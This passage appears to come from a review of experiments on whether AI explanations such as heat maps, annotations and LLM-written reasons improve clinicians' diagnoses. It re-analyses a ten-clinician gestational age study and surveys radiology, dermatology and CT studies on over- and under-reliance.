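|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Answers inside the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
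| Seconds per image | – | 17.2 | 19.6 |

The model's estimates significantly reduced clinicians' average error, by 7.8 days (p = 0.008). Adding explanations significantly changed only confidence, which rose slightly. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. Accordingly, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance in stage 3.

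Clinicians also became less comfortable with using such algorithms in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.30 before the study to 3.50 after it (p = 0.046). They did not rate their comfort between stages 2 and 3, so the drop may have come from seeing the model make mistakes rather than from the explanations.

### Re-analysing the ten changes

Nicolson and colleagues list how much each clinician's average error changed, in days, between stages 2 and 3. A negative number is an improvement:

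−7.1, −7.1, −5.9, −2.8, −1.1, −0.2, +0.4, +1.2, +4.4, +4.6

The calculations below are not in the paper. The mean change is −1.4 days, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the changes are spread, is 4.3 days. The uncertainty in the mean follows from these:

standard error = 4.3 ÷ √10 = 1.4 days

95% confidence interval = −1.4 ± 2.26 × 1.4 = about −4.5 to +1.7 days

The 2.26 comes from the t distribution and allows for having only ten clinicians. The interval contains the average effects that are reasonably compatible with the data, from an improvement of four and a half days, more than half the improvement from the model's estimates, to a deterioration of nearly two days. "Not significant" means only that the interval includes zero, so the explanations may still have had an effect.

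The paper compares the two stages with independent t-tests, which are meant for two separate groups of people. But the same ten clinicians took part in both stages, and those who were poor at the task in stage 2 were usually poor at it in stage 3. In an independent test, these lasting differences in skill add to the uncertainty about the explanation's effect, and the confidence interval runs from about −6.6 to +3.8 days. A paired test uses each clinician's change between stages, so the differences in skill cancel out and the interval is about 40% narrower. The result is still not significant (p = 0.35 instead of 0.6), but in a slightly larger study the choice of test could easily determine whether it was.

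Decision time is a clearer case of reading too much into a non-significant result. Under the heading "Explanations did not slow participants", the paper reports an increase of 2.4 seconds per image (p = 0.66). The confidence interval calculated from the published SDs, treating the groups as independent, runs from about 9 seconds faster to 13 seconds slower. The task took 17 seconds, so the explanations could have nearly doubled the time without the study detecting it.

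### How many clinicians a study needs

A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison, the approximate number of clinicians is:

number needed = 7.85 × (SD of the changes ÷ smallest average change worth detecting)²

The table uses the SD of 4.3 days and adds a small correction for small samples.

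| Average change to detect | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|
| 4 days | 12 |
| 3 days | 19 |
| 2 days | 39 |
| 1.4 days | about 80 |
| 1 day | about 150 |

With ten clinicians, the study had a good chance of detecting an average change only if it was 4.3 days or more. The figure of 80 clinicians is rough, because ten changes give a poor estimate of the SD. The true SD could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 days, so the number needed could be anywhere from about 40 to 270.

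*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) recommends starting from the smallest effect that would matter clinically, so the next study should also not be planned around 1.4 days just because this one found that difference. If obstetricians thought a change of less than three days made no difference to care, about 20 clinicians would be enough.

### Showing that an explanation makes little difference

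Researchers sometimes want to show that an explanation has no important effect, for instance to justify using a simpler display. A non-significant result can't show this, but an equivalence test can. The researchers first set a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant. They then test whether they can rule out both a benefit and a harm larger than this. If each of these two tests uses the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

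For the ten clinicians, the 90% interval is about −3.9 to +1.2 days. The explained and unexplained displays would count as equivalent with a margin of four days either way, but not with a margin of three, because a benefit of 3.9 days remains possible. Researchers therefore have to set the margin before they see the data.

A non-inferiority test checks only whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. Hillis and Schartz describe it for comparing scans. If a hospital would accept explanations that increased the error by up to two days, the ten clinicians' results would pass, because the 95% interval ends at +1.7 days. The study is therefore better evidence against a large average harm than against a useful benefit, provided that nothing else improved between the stages.

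### The effect of going last

Every clinician saw the explanations last, on their third attempt at the same images. Practice could therefore account for the whole improvement or hide harm from the explanations, while boredom could hide a benefit. The insulin experiment by He and colleagues has the same weakness. No analysis of these data can separate the effect of the explanations from that of the third attempt, because no clinician had one without the other.

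When researchers vary the order of the conditions, they can estimate its effect. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), a paper on AI that reads breast tissue samples, describes a crossover study in which readers worked both with and without AI. The analysis adjusted for the study period, the task and the readers' experience, and accounted for the similarity between answers from the same reader. The paper also tested whether the order of the conditions affected accuracy and found no significant effect (p ≥ 0.607). The adjustment is more reassuring than the test, because a non-significant result does not prove that order had no effect.

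Reversing the order would be awkward in the gestational age study, since clinicians can't forget what they learned from an explanation. Instead, after stage 2, researchers could randomly assign half of the clinicians to see explanations and the other half to repeat stage 2 without them. The difference between the two groups' changes would be the effect of the explanations. Detecting a difference of 1.4 days would take about 160 clinicians per group, but this design would also show how much clinicians' results change when nothing new is added.

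### Real differences or chance

Nicolson and colleagues emphasise how differently clinicians responded. Six improved in stage 3 and four got worse. One clinician's answers fell inside the model's range 49% of the time before explanations and 98% with them, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions.

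That comment describes a real and worrying response. But some clinicians would have got worse even if the explanations had helped everyone equally, because nobody performs exactly the same twice. The variation between clinicians therefore has two parts:

variance of observed changes = variance of real changes + variance due to chance

The observed variance is about 18.7 (an SD of 4.3 days). Estimating how much of this is due to chance requires each clinician's results for individual images, which the paper doesn't give. It does report that the size of clinicians' errors had an SD of 19.8 days when they worked alone. If errors in stages 2 and 3 varied that much and were unrelated, chance would give a clinician's average change over 65 images an SD of about 3.5 days. The true figure is probably lower, because an image that is hard in one stage tends to be hard in the next. However, this calculation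 leaves out bad days that affect all 65 of a clinician's images, which would raise the figure.

Once researchers have an estimate of chance variation, they can adjust each clinician's result with a method called empirical Bayes, which moves it towards the group's mean. The noisier the results, the further they move:

adjusted change = mean + share of variance that is real × (observed change − mean)

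The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the amount of chance variation. The 2-day figure is an assumption, and the 3.5-day figure is the rough estimate above.

| SD due to chance | Share of variance that is real | Clinician who improved by 7.1 days | Clinician who got worse by 4.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 79% | −5.9 | +3.3 |
| 3.5 days | 35% | −3.3 | +0.7 |

With chance variation of 3.5 days, there is almost no evidence that explanations harmed anyone. Even if explanations reduced every clinician's error by 1.4 days, that much variation would make three or four in ten clinicians look worse. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that explanations made some clinicians less accurate.

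Finding out which clinicians benefit is harder still. The paper reports that nothing known before stage 3, including age and experience, predicted who would improve. But with ten people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be significant, so the study would have missed most useful predictors.

Nicolson and colleagues found one strong correlation, between how helpful clinicians afterwards said the explanations had been and how much they improved (r = −0.74, negative because improvement means less error). They take this as a sign that clinicians knew whether the explanations were helping them, unlike the doctors in the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues. But the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.93 to −0.21, and the researchers also tested many other characteristics and opinions. There were exceptions too, such as a clinician whose error fell by 2.8 days but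 who said the explanations hadn't really influenced them. Because clinicians gave these ratings after stage 3, a hospital couldn't use them to decide in advance who should see explanations.

### Clinicians and cases as samples

Averaging each clinician's 65 answers before analysing them is a simple, safe way to avoid treating every answer as independent. For the rise in confidence between stages 1 and 2, the paper reports a p-value far below 0.001 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With ten clinicians, that test can't give a value below about 0.002, even if all ten change in the same direction, so the researchers must have used ratings of individual images. But 65 ratings from one person give less information than one rating from each of 65 people. If differences between clinicians accounted for 30% of the variation in the changes, the 650 ratings would carry about as much information as 32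 independent ones. For the same reason, the smaller rise in confidence when explanations were added (p = 0.014) may be less certain than it looks.

Cases are a sample too. Another 65 images might suit the explanations better or worse, and the paired interval of −4.5 to +1.7 days doesn't fully allow for that. It describes what other clinicians might do with the same images. To draw conclusions about other clinicians and other patients, researchers use a multi-reader multi-case analysis. A common version, the Obuchowski–Rockette model, describes each reader's score (often an AUC) with each display as a sum:

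score = overall average + effect of the display + reader's general skill + reader's own response to the display + error

The error terms are correlated because all the readers judged the same cases, so an unusually easy set would raise everyone's score. The previous calculation tried to separate each reader's own response to the display from chance. If that response varies a lot between readers, adding cases can't make up for having few readers.

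Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They calculate how many cases a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC.

| Readers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

If the researchers wanted to draw conclusions only about those five radiologists, 126 cases would be enough. Hillis and Schartz rightly complain that many studies don't state whether their conclusions apply only to the readers studied or to readers in general. They recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for general conclusions. Keeping readers in separate groups requires more of them, since it takes about 20 readers who each use only one kind of scan to match the statistical power of eight who use both. Separate groups may still be worthwhile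 for studying explanations, because clinicians can't unlearn an explanation they have seen.

A mixed model applies the same idea to individual answers. It estimates one average effect of the explanation, called a fixed effect, and treats clinicians and cases as random samples that vary around it. For the gestational age study, a suitable model would be:

error on one image = average + effect of explanation + clinician's skill + clinician's response to explanation + difficulty of the image + image's response to explanation + remaining chance

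Researchers can leave out terms that the data are too sparse to estimate, but leaving out the term for each clinician's response to the explanation usually makes the result look more certain than it is. For yes-or-no answers, they use a generalised linear mixed model. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* uses the Obuchowski–Rockette model for AUC and mixed models for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

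### Which radiologists benefit from AI predictions

The best evidence on differences between clinicians comes from a much larger experiment in which the AI gave no explanations. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed results from 140 of the 227 radiologists in the experiment that Rajpurkar described in his keynote. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings. They did this with and without the AI's probabilities, in random order. The correct answer was the average probability given by five specialists.

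After empirical Bayes adjustment, the effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points. Without AI, their average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. To show how large the differences were, Yu and colleagues divided the radiologists at the median effect. AI reduced the average error of the upper half by 0.47 points and increased that of the lower half by 0.36. Because the two halves of any sorted list will differ, it means little that they report this difference as highly significant. The spread that remains after the adjustment is better evidence of real differences.

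Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. Surprisingly, a radiologist's error without AI did not predict this either, although a simple analysis would have suggested that it did, because of regression to the mean. A radiologist who by chance makes more mistakes than usual without AI will probably do better next time whatever help she gets, so she will seem to be a weak reader who benefited from AI.

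Yu and colleagues avoided this problem with split sampling, estimating each radiologist's skill and the effect of AI from different patients. When they used the same patients for both, radiologists appeared to gain 0.36 points more from AI for each extra point of error they made without it. With split sampling, this association was no longer significant.

The gestational age study carries the same risk. The published SDs and the ten clinicians' changes in error imply a correlation of about −0.8 between a clinician's error in stage 2 and the change in stage 3, so the weakest clinicians tended to improve most. The explanations may have helped them, or they may have done unusually badly in stage 2 by chance. The SD of the clinicians' errors fell from 6.6 to 4.2 days, which regression to the mean wouldn't cause by itself, but with ten clinicians the fall could also be chance. Nicolson and colleagues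 could check by using half of the images to identify the weakest clinicians and the other half to measure their improvement.

The quality of the AI's advice mattered more than which radiologist received it. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points, though gaps that large were rare. A radiologist's measured benefit therefore depends partly on which cases she was given.

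In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) uses data from all 227 radiologists to challenge the finding about skill. He converted their probabilities into yes-or-no answers and, like Yu and colleagues, measured skill and benefit on separate cases. Skill alone fell just short of significantly predicting benefit (p = 0.052). He then added calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. The average gain from AI was 0.52 percentage points. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those one SD less accurate gained 0.69 points more (p = 0.005). Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists one SD better calibrated gained 0.49 points more (p = 0.026).

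The accuracy result is the stronger of the two. The calibration result depends heavily on 35 radiologists who always saw the AI's predictions on their second look at a case, so their gains include any effect of practice. Without them, the calibration result is not significant (p = 0.13), but the accuracy result is (p = 0.026). Neither is significant among the 140 radiologists Martin selected to approximate Yu's sample. He did not register the analysis in advance. It also uses the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication.

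Other studies often find that less experienced clinicians benefit more. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports this pattern for fractures, and *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* finds it in several cancer studies, though many of the experience groups had only one reader. In a review of lung nodule detection, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, junior readers' sensitivity rose by 17.4% and senior readers' by 11 percentage points. According to the review, these figures don't justify concluding that juniors benefit more, because only one study reported results for senior readers and studies defined "junior" differently. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which experts and non-experts gained about equally, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which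 experts did. Less experienced clinicians probably benefit more in some tasks, but experience is a poor basis for deciding who should get AI.

Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response directly before deciding whether to give them AI. This would require each radiologist to read many images. In the gestational age study, chance variation was 2 to 3.5 days over 65 images, and reducing it to one day would take between 260 and 800 images per clinician. Nicolson and colleagues prefer to look for explanations that most clinicians respond to in the same way, for example by linking the explanations to diagnostic guidelines. This is more practical for most hospitals, though a study would still need enough clinicians to show that their responses had become more alike.

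## What experiments with clinicians have found

The gestational age study by Nicolson and colleagues had only ten clinicians, which is typical of this field. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants from their review, because such results are unlikely to hold for clinicians in general. The remaining 45 studies had a median of 86 participants. Thirteen of the 45 tested how explanations affected clinicians' performance, and ten tested effects on attitudes such as trust.

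| Outcome | Explanations raised it | No effect | Explanations lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust and similar attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The count is crude because it gives small and large effects the same weight, and because "no effect" usually means only that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Jackson and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations increased clinicians' trust, although this happened in only 4 of the 10 studies. Two of the three decreases came from explanations of wrong advice, where lower trust is a good result.

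In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful. Two of these were also among the five studies in which explanations improved performance. Persuasive explanations produce both effects when most of the advice is right.

Only 5 of the 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. In the other 40, when explanations did not improve performance, it is often unclear whether clinicians ignored them or followed them in the wrong cases. The studies also covered a narrow range of tasks, with 36 on diagnosis and 29 using images or video. In 12 studies, the researchers wrote the advice themselves.

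### More favourable reviews

Other reviews are more favourable. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or ways of showing the AI's uncertainty. They report that 38 of the 53 found benefits for interpretability and accuracy, while 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or causing over-reliance. At least seven studies found both, since the two counts total 60. The review set no minimum number of participants, and it counts better interpretability as a benefit, although this is much easier to achieve than better diagnosis.

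*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. It reports a positive effect on clinical decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured this directly. But about two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer evaluators. Studies could also compare explained AI with no AI at all, so some of these effects may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation.

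In one study that Ud Din and colleagues review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. Ud Din and colleagues list the whole 6-point rise among the positive results, but the heat map accounts for only 0.8 points of it, which was not significant. They acknowledge this later in the review, and add that 31% of the decisions neurosurgeons changed because of the heat map were changes for the worse.

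Ud Din and colleagues rated only 8 of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. According to their descriptions, three of the eight recorded clinicians' diagnoses, and none of those three found that explanations improved diagnosis. One was the neurosurgery experiment. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer were less accurate with increasingly detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the tool. In the third, doctors in a working emergency department did not change their diagnoses. Most of the other five studies measured how clear, satisfying or useful people found the explanations.

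Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. One of the two findings of harm is uncertain. It comes from the COVID-19 study by Bergomi and colleagues, in which clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Every prediction came with explanations, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have agreed less without them.

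### Heat maps and examples

Ud Din and colleagues think the results depend on the type of explanation. Of the 51 studies they reviewed, 37 used attribution, mostly heat maps. Clinicians generally liked these explanations, but the better studies rarely found that they improved diagnosis. Eleven studies used examples, such as similar past cases or counterfactual images, and Ud Din and colleagues found that these studies had the most consistently positive results. They suggest that examples make clinicians compare alternatives, while a heat map lets them look passively at a highlighted area.

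Example-based explanations may plausibly work better than heat maps, but the evidence is thin. The strongest study of them randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heat map. Counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, so the study is weak evidence about doctors, although Ud Din and colleagues count them among their 861 "clinicians". Heat maps also do well on trust and satisfaction.

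Two smaller studies measured diagnostic accuracy. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten clinicians a "judicial" display, which shows the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues report that it improved accuracy and helped clinicians match their trust to the quality of the advice. Both displays were designed to slow clinicians down and make them think, so the benefit may come from that rather than from the use of examples.

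Six studies used concept-based explanations, which are given in terms that doctors already use, such as anatomical landmarks. Three studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison between these and heat maps. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly because the maps often highlighted the wrong place. In another, also with ten radiologists, such explanations did not help them detect lesions. In the third, interactive concept-based explanations made seven radiologists' scores for suspicious areas more accurate. But the studies used different designs, and with so few radiologists, the difference could easily be due to chance.

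### Wrong advice in the older experiments

Four experiments published between 2021 and 2024 come up often in debates about explanations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in written cases. The advice did not significantly improve their choices overall. When wrong advice came with a short, easily understood explanation, they chose significantly worse than they did without AI. Because the comparison is with no AI, the wrong advice alone may have caused the worse choices, so the result does not prove that simple explanations mislead doctors, though it is sometimes cited as proof.

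*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues, better isolates the effect of the explanation. It tested 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on written cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Every participant saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, always predict pneumonia in patients over a certain age. Half also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the chest X-rays. With the biased model, these highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

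Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have warned participants about the biased model, but they restored only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost with it. The confidence interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have slightly reduced accuracy or may have prevented more than half of the loss. Jackson and colleagues list the experiment among those in which explanations had no effect. The results don't suggest that heat maps made wrong advice more persuasive either, since accuracy with the biased model was, if anything, slightly higher when participants saw the maps.

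In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists, internists and emergency physicians advice and asked them to make diagnoses from chest X-rays. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and arrows marked the relevant area, and the non-radiologists benefited most. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the researchers say that physicians rated the advice about as highly whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

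All of the advice in that experiment was correct, which favours any display that makes advice more persuasive. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, *Do as AI say* (2021), included wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues report that this advice made diagnoses worse and that experts were less likely than other physicians to follow it.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two kinds of AI explanation in a study of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. A local explanation marked the area of the chest X-ray behind the AI's finding, while a global explanation showed how the AI reaches that finding in general, by comparison with typical images.

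| AI's advice | Accuracy with local explanation | Accuracy with global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations clearly helped physicians use correct advice and saved them time. When the advice was wrong, physicians' accuracy was very low with either type of explanation. Marking an area on the image therefore did not protect them from a wrong finding, though this comparison can't show whether either type of explanation is better than none.

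### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The result of a brain-scan experiment that attracted attention in October 2026 seems to favour explanations. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues first reported it in a 2024 preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, and *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published it. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised participants (other physicians and medical trainees) looked for bleeding in 50 CT scans of the head. They read every scan in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with the AI's finding, and with both the finding and annotations on the scan. The AI was correct on 80% of the scans.

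Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises the published results. When the AI was right and its finding came with annotations, participants' odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). If their accuracy on these scans without AI were 80%, that would raise it to about 88%. But the comparison combines the effects of the finding and the annotations, and it leaves out scans the AI got wrong, so it doesn't justify the headline that explanations improve accuracy.

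Gaube and colleagues also compare the annotations with the AI's finding alone, which gives better evidence that the annotations helped. They report that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding, but did not make reading faster. Participants, especially the less specialised ones, also rated the annotated advice as more useful.

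Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance, but this depends partly on how often the AI was right. Yesil defines under-reliance as a final decision that conflicts with correct advice. When the only question is whether there is bleeding, this includes every mistake on the 40 scans the AI got right, even mistakes unrelated to distrust of the AI. Over-reliance was possible only on the 10 scans it got wrong. Suppose a doctor makes five mistakes on the 40 scans and follows wrong advice on four of the other 10. Under-reliance then accounts for more of her mistakes, although she goes against correct advice only 12.5% of the time and follows wrong advice 40% of the time. A hospital with an equally accurate AI should still worry about under-reliance, but the result doesn't show that doctors are good at spotting the AI's mistakes.

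*Calibrating Reliance* tested more than 300 medical professionals on tasks such as reading knee MRI scans and heart tracings. They answered first and then saw the AI's advice, which raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

Two experiments on melanoma diagnosis had different results on whether explaining AI predictions makes dermatologists more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate when the predictions came with explanations than when they did not (P = 0.013). An earlier study of similar explanations, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found only a small, non-significant gain in accuracy. The dermatologists in the 2024 experiment gave their diagnoses in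 two phases. If the phase with explanations came second, as it did in the earlier study, practice may account for some of the gain.

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: similar images, a heat map, or reasons written by an LLM. According to HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), the physicians did best without an explanation. All three explanations made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. The LLM's reasons also made them more confident when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones.

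Xu and colleagues used a model designed to work equally well on different skin tones. It improved accuracy and reduced the differences in diagnosis between them. For the physicians, then, a better model helped more than any of the explanations did.

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a conversational AI with 22 general practitioners. For each of 40 patients with lung disease, the doctors chose a diagnosis from three options. The AI explained its advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and it made mistakes more often in half of the blocks of cases than in the other half.

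| Format | Accuracy | Seconds per case | Mental effort | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 | 8.35 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 | 7.92 | 4.17 |

The format of the explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, but the experiment had little chance of detecting one. Each format accounts for 220 answers, and the best and worst differ by only four correct answers. Even with the less reliable AI, doctors were right 95.5% of the time, so they were already rejecting most of its mistakes. Harder cases would have left more room for the explanations to improve accuracy. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment can help a designer choose a format but can't show that doctors need an explanation.

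Chu and colleagues found that flowcharts were the slowest format for doctors to use and the most tiring. Doctors trusted highlighted text most and preferred it most often, partly because chatbots had made it familiar, but the decision tree took less effort than highlighted text. Trust fell from 4.66 with the more reliable AI to 2.72 with the less reliable one, so the doctors noticed the difference in quality.

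### Alternatives to explaining the advice

Xu and colleagues' results partly support Cabitza and Parimbelli's proposal to give doctors information about reliability instead of explanations. Doctors did best in a condition where they saw both the AI's prediction and its confidence. But they saw both in every condition, so the experiment can't show how much seeing the confidence helped.

Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested whether clinicians benefit from seeing how certain the AI is. In one, showing certainty levels improved diagnosis on average, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain, perhaps because they stopped checking its advice. In another study, telling clinicians how well the AI performed overall increased their trust. This could help clinicians who follow the AI too rarely, but it can't help them decide which advice to reject, because the overall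 accuracy figure is the same for every patient.

Another option is to ask clinicians for their own answer first. Xu and colleagues found that people relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation before making up their minds, and suggest that committing to an initial diagnosis may reduce over-reliance. An article in *European Radiology* likewise recommends that radiologists write down their own reading before seeing the AI's output (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*). But clinicians who have written down an answer may be reluctant to change it. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, clinicians did better when they saw the advice first. If under-reliance is the bigger problem, as in the brain scan experiment, asking for an answer first could make it worse.

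The wording of advice also affects how often people follow it. In an experiment on emergency decisions by Adam and colleagues (2022), included in the review by Jackson and colleagues, people followed an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it only described the situation. A hospital could therefore reduce reliance on a doubtful model by rewording its output, without adding explanations. But people may then ignore more of the good advice too, as they may when they are asked for an answer first.

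### Why the results differ

The table lists the experiments that compared explained with unexplained advice and measured diagnosis.

| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Heat maps | Slightly higher accuracy, not significant with the biased model |
| *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* | Radiologists and other physicians | Arrows | Higher accuracy, but all the advice was right |
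| Neurosurgery experiment reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues | 35 neurosurgeons | Heat maps | 0.8 points higher, not significant |
| Breast cancer experiment reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues | 28 clinicians | Marked tumours | Lower accuracy |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 dermatologists | Features a dermatologist would look for | Higher accuracy |
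| Gaube and colleagues | 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees | Annotations | Better performance, mainly on difficult scans with bleeding |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | Similar images, heat maps or LLM reasons | Physicians did best without one |

The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues is missing because GPT-4's advice changed along with its explanation.

**Expertise.** Experts seem more sceptical of AI than non-experts. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, they trusted it less or found it less helpful in four of five studies, and agreed with it less often in five of ten. It is less clear whether expertise determines who benefits from explanations. Physicians who were not radiologists gained most from arrows on X-rays, but dermatologists' experience with dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) did not predict how much explanations helped them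 (correlation −0.08). Jackson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts. In a neurology experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

Orson Xu, the lead author of the dermatology experiment, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". His experiment supports the claim about beginners better than the claim about experts, since the physicians did best with no explanation. Lay people also judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed the diseases that might explain a skin condition, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the task.

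Tschandl and colleagues (2020) concluded from an experiment on skin cancer that experts who are confident in their diagnosis should ignore the AI. This is right only if experts' confident diagnoses are more accurate than the AI's in the same cases, which will be true less often as models improve. A hospital can check this on stored cases before deciding who should see the AI's advice.

**Type of explanation.** No type of explanation in the table is clearly best. Heat maps did little in two experiments, and marks on the image helped in two others but did harm in the breast cancer experiment. Direct comparisons are rare. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that compared different explanations of individual decisions, and neither showed a difference in performance. Prinster and colleagues found a difference, but only when the AI's advice was correct. The type of explanation probably matters,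 but there isn't enough evidence to choose examples over heat maps for a new system.

**The quality of the advice** has the best support of the possible causes. Wrong advice made clinicians perform worse in 9 of the 10 studies for which Jackson and colleagues report this result. The harm can be far larger than any effect of an explanation. In Jabbour's experiment, replacing the ordinary model with the biased one lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points without heat maps and 13.5 with them, while the heat maps changed accuracy by about 2 points.

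The evidence is mixed on whether explanations are useful when the advice is good and harmful when it is bad. The three studies in which explanations made wrong advice more harmful support this, but in Jabbour's experiment heat maps had about the same effect with both models. The kind of mistake may also matter. Xu and colleagues found that the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when an image had unusual features or irrelevant objects. An explanation that drew attention to such an object might help a doctor reject the advice, but a test with randomly chosen mistakes could miss this.

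An explanation is most useful to a clinician if it makes checking the advice easier than doing the task from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for this outside medicine. According to *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures*, they found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were just as complex.

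This could explain some of the medical results. A small bleed is hard to find in a CT scan of the whole head, but easier to confirm once an annotation marks it. With a mole or an enlarged heart, the doctor already knows where to look, and the difficult part is interpreting what she sees. A heat map in the right place doesn't help her do that. The melanoma explanations, by contrast, point to features that dermatologists know how to judge.

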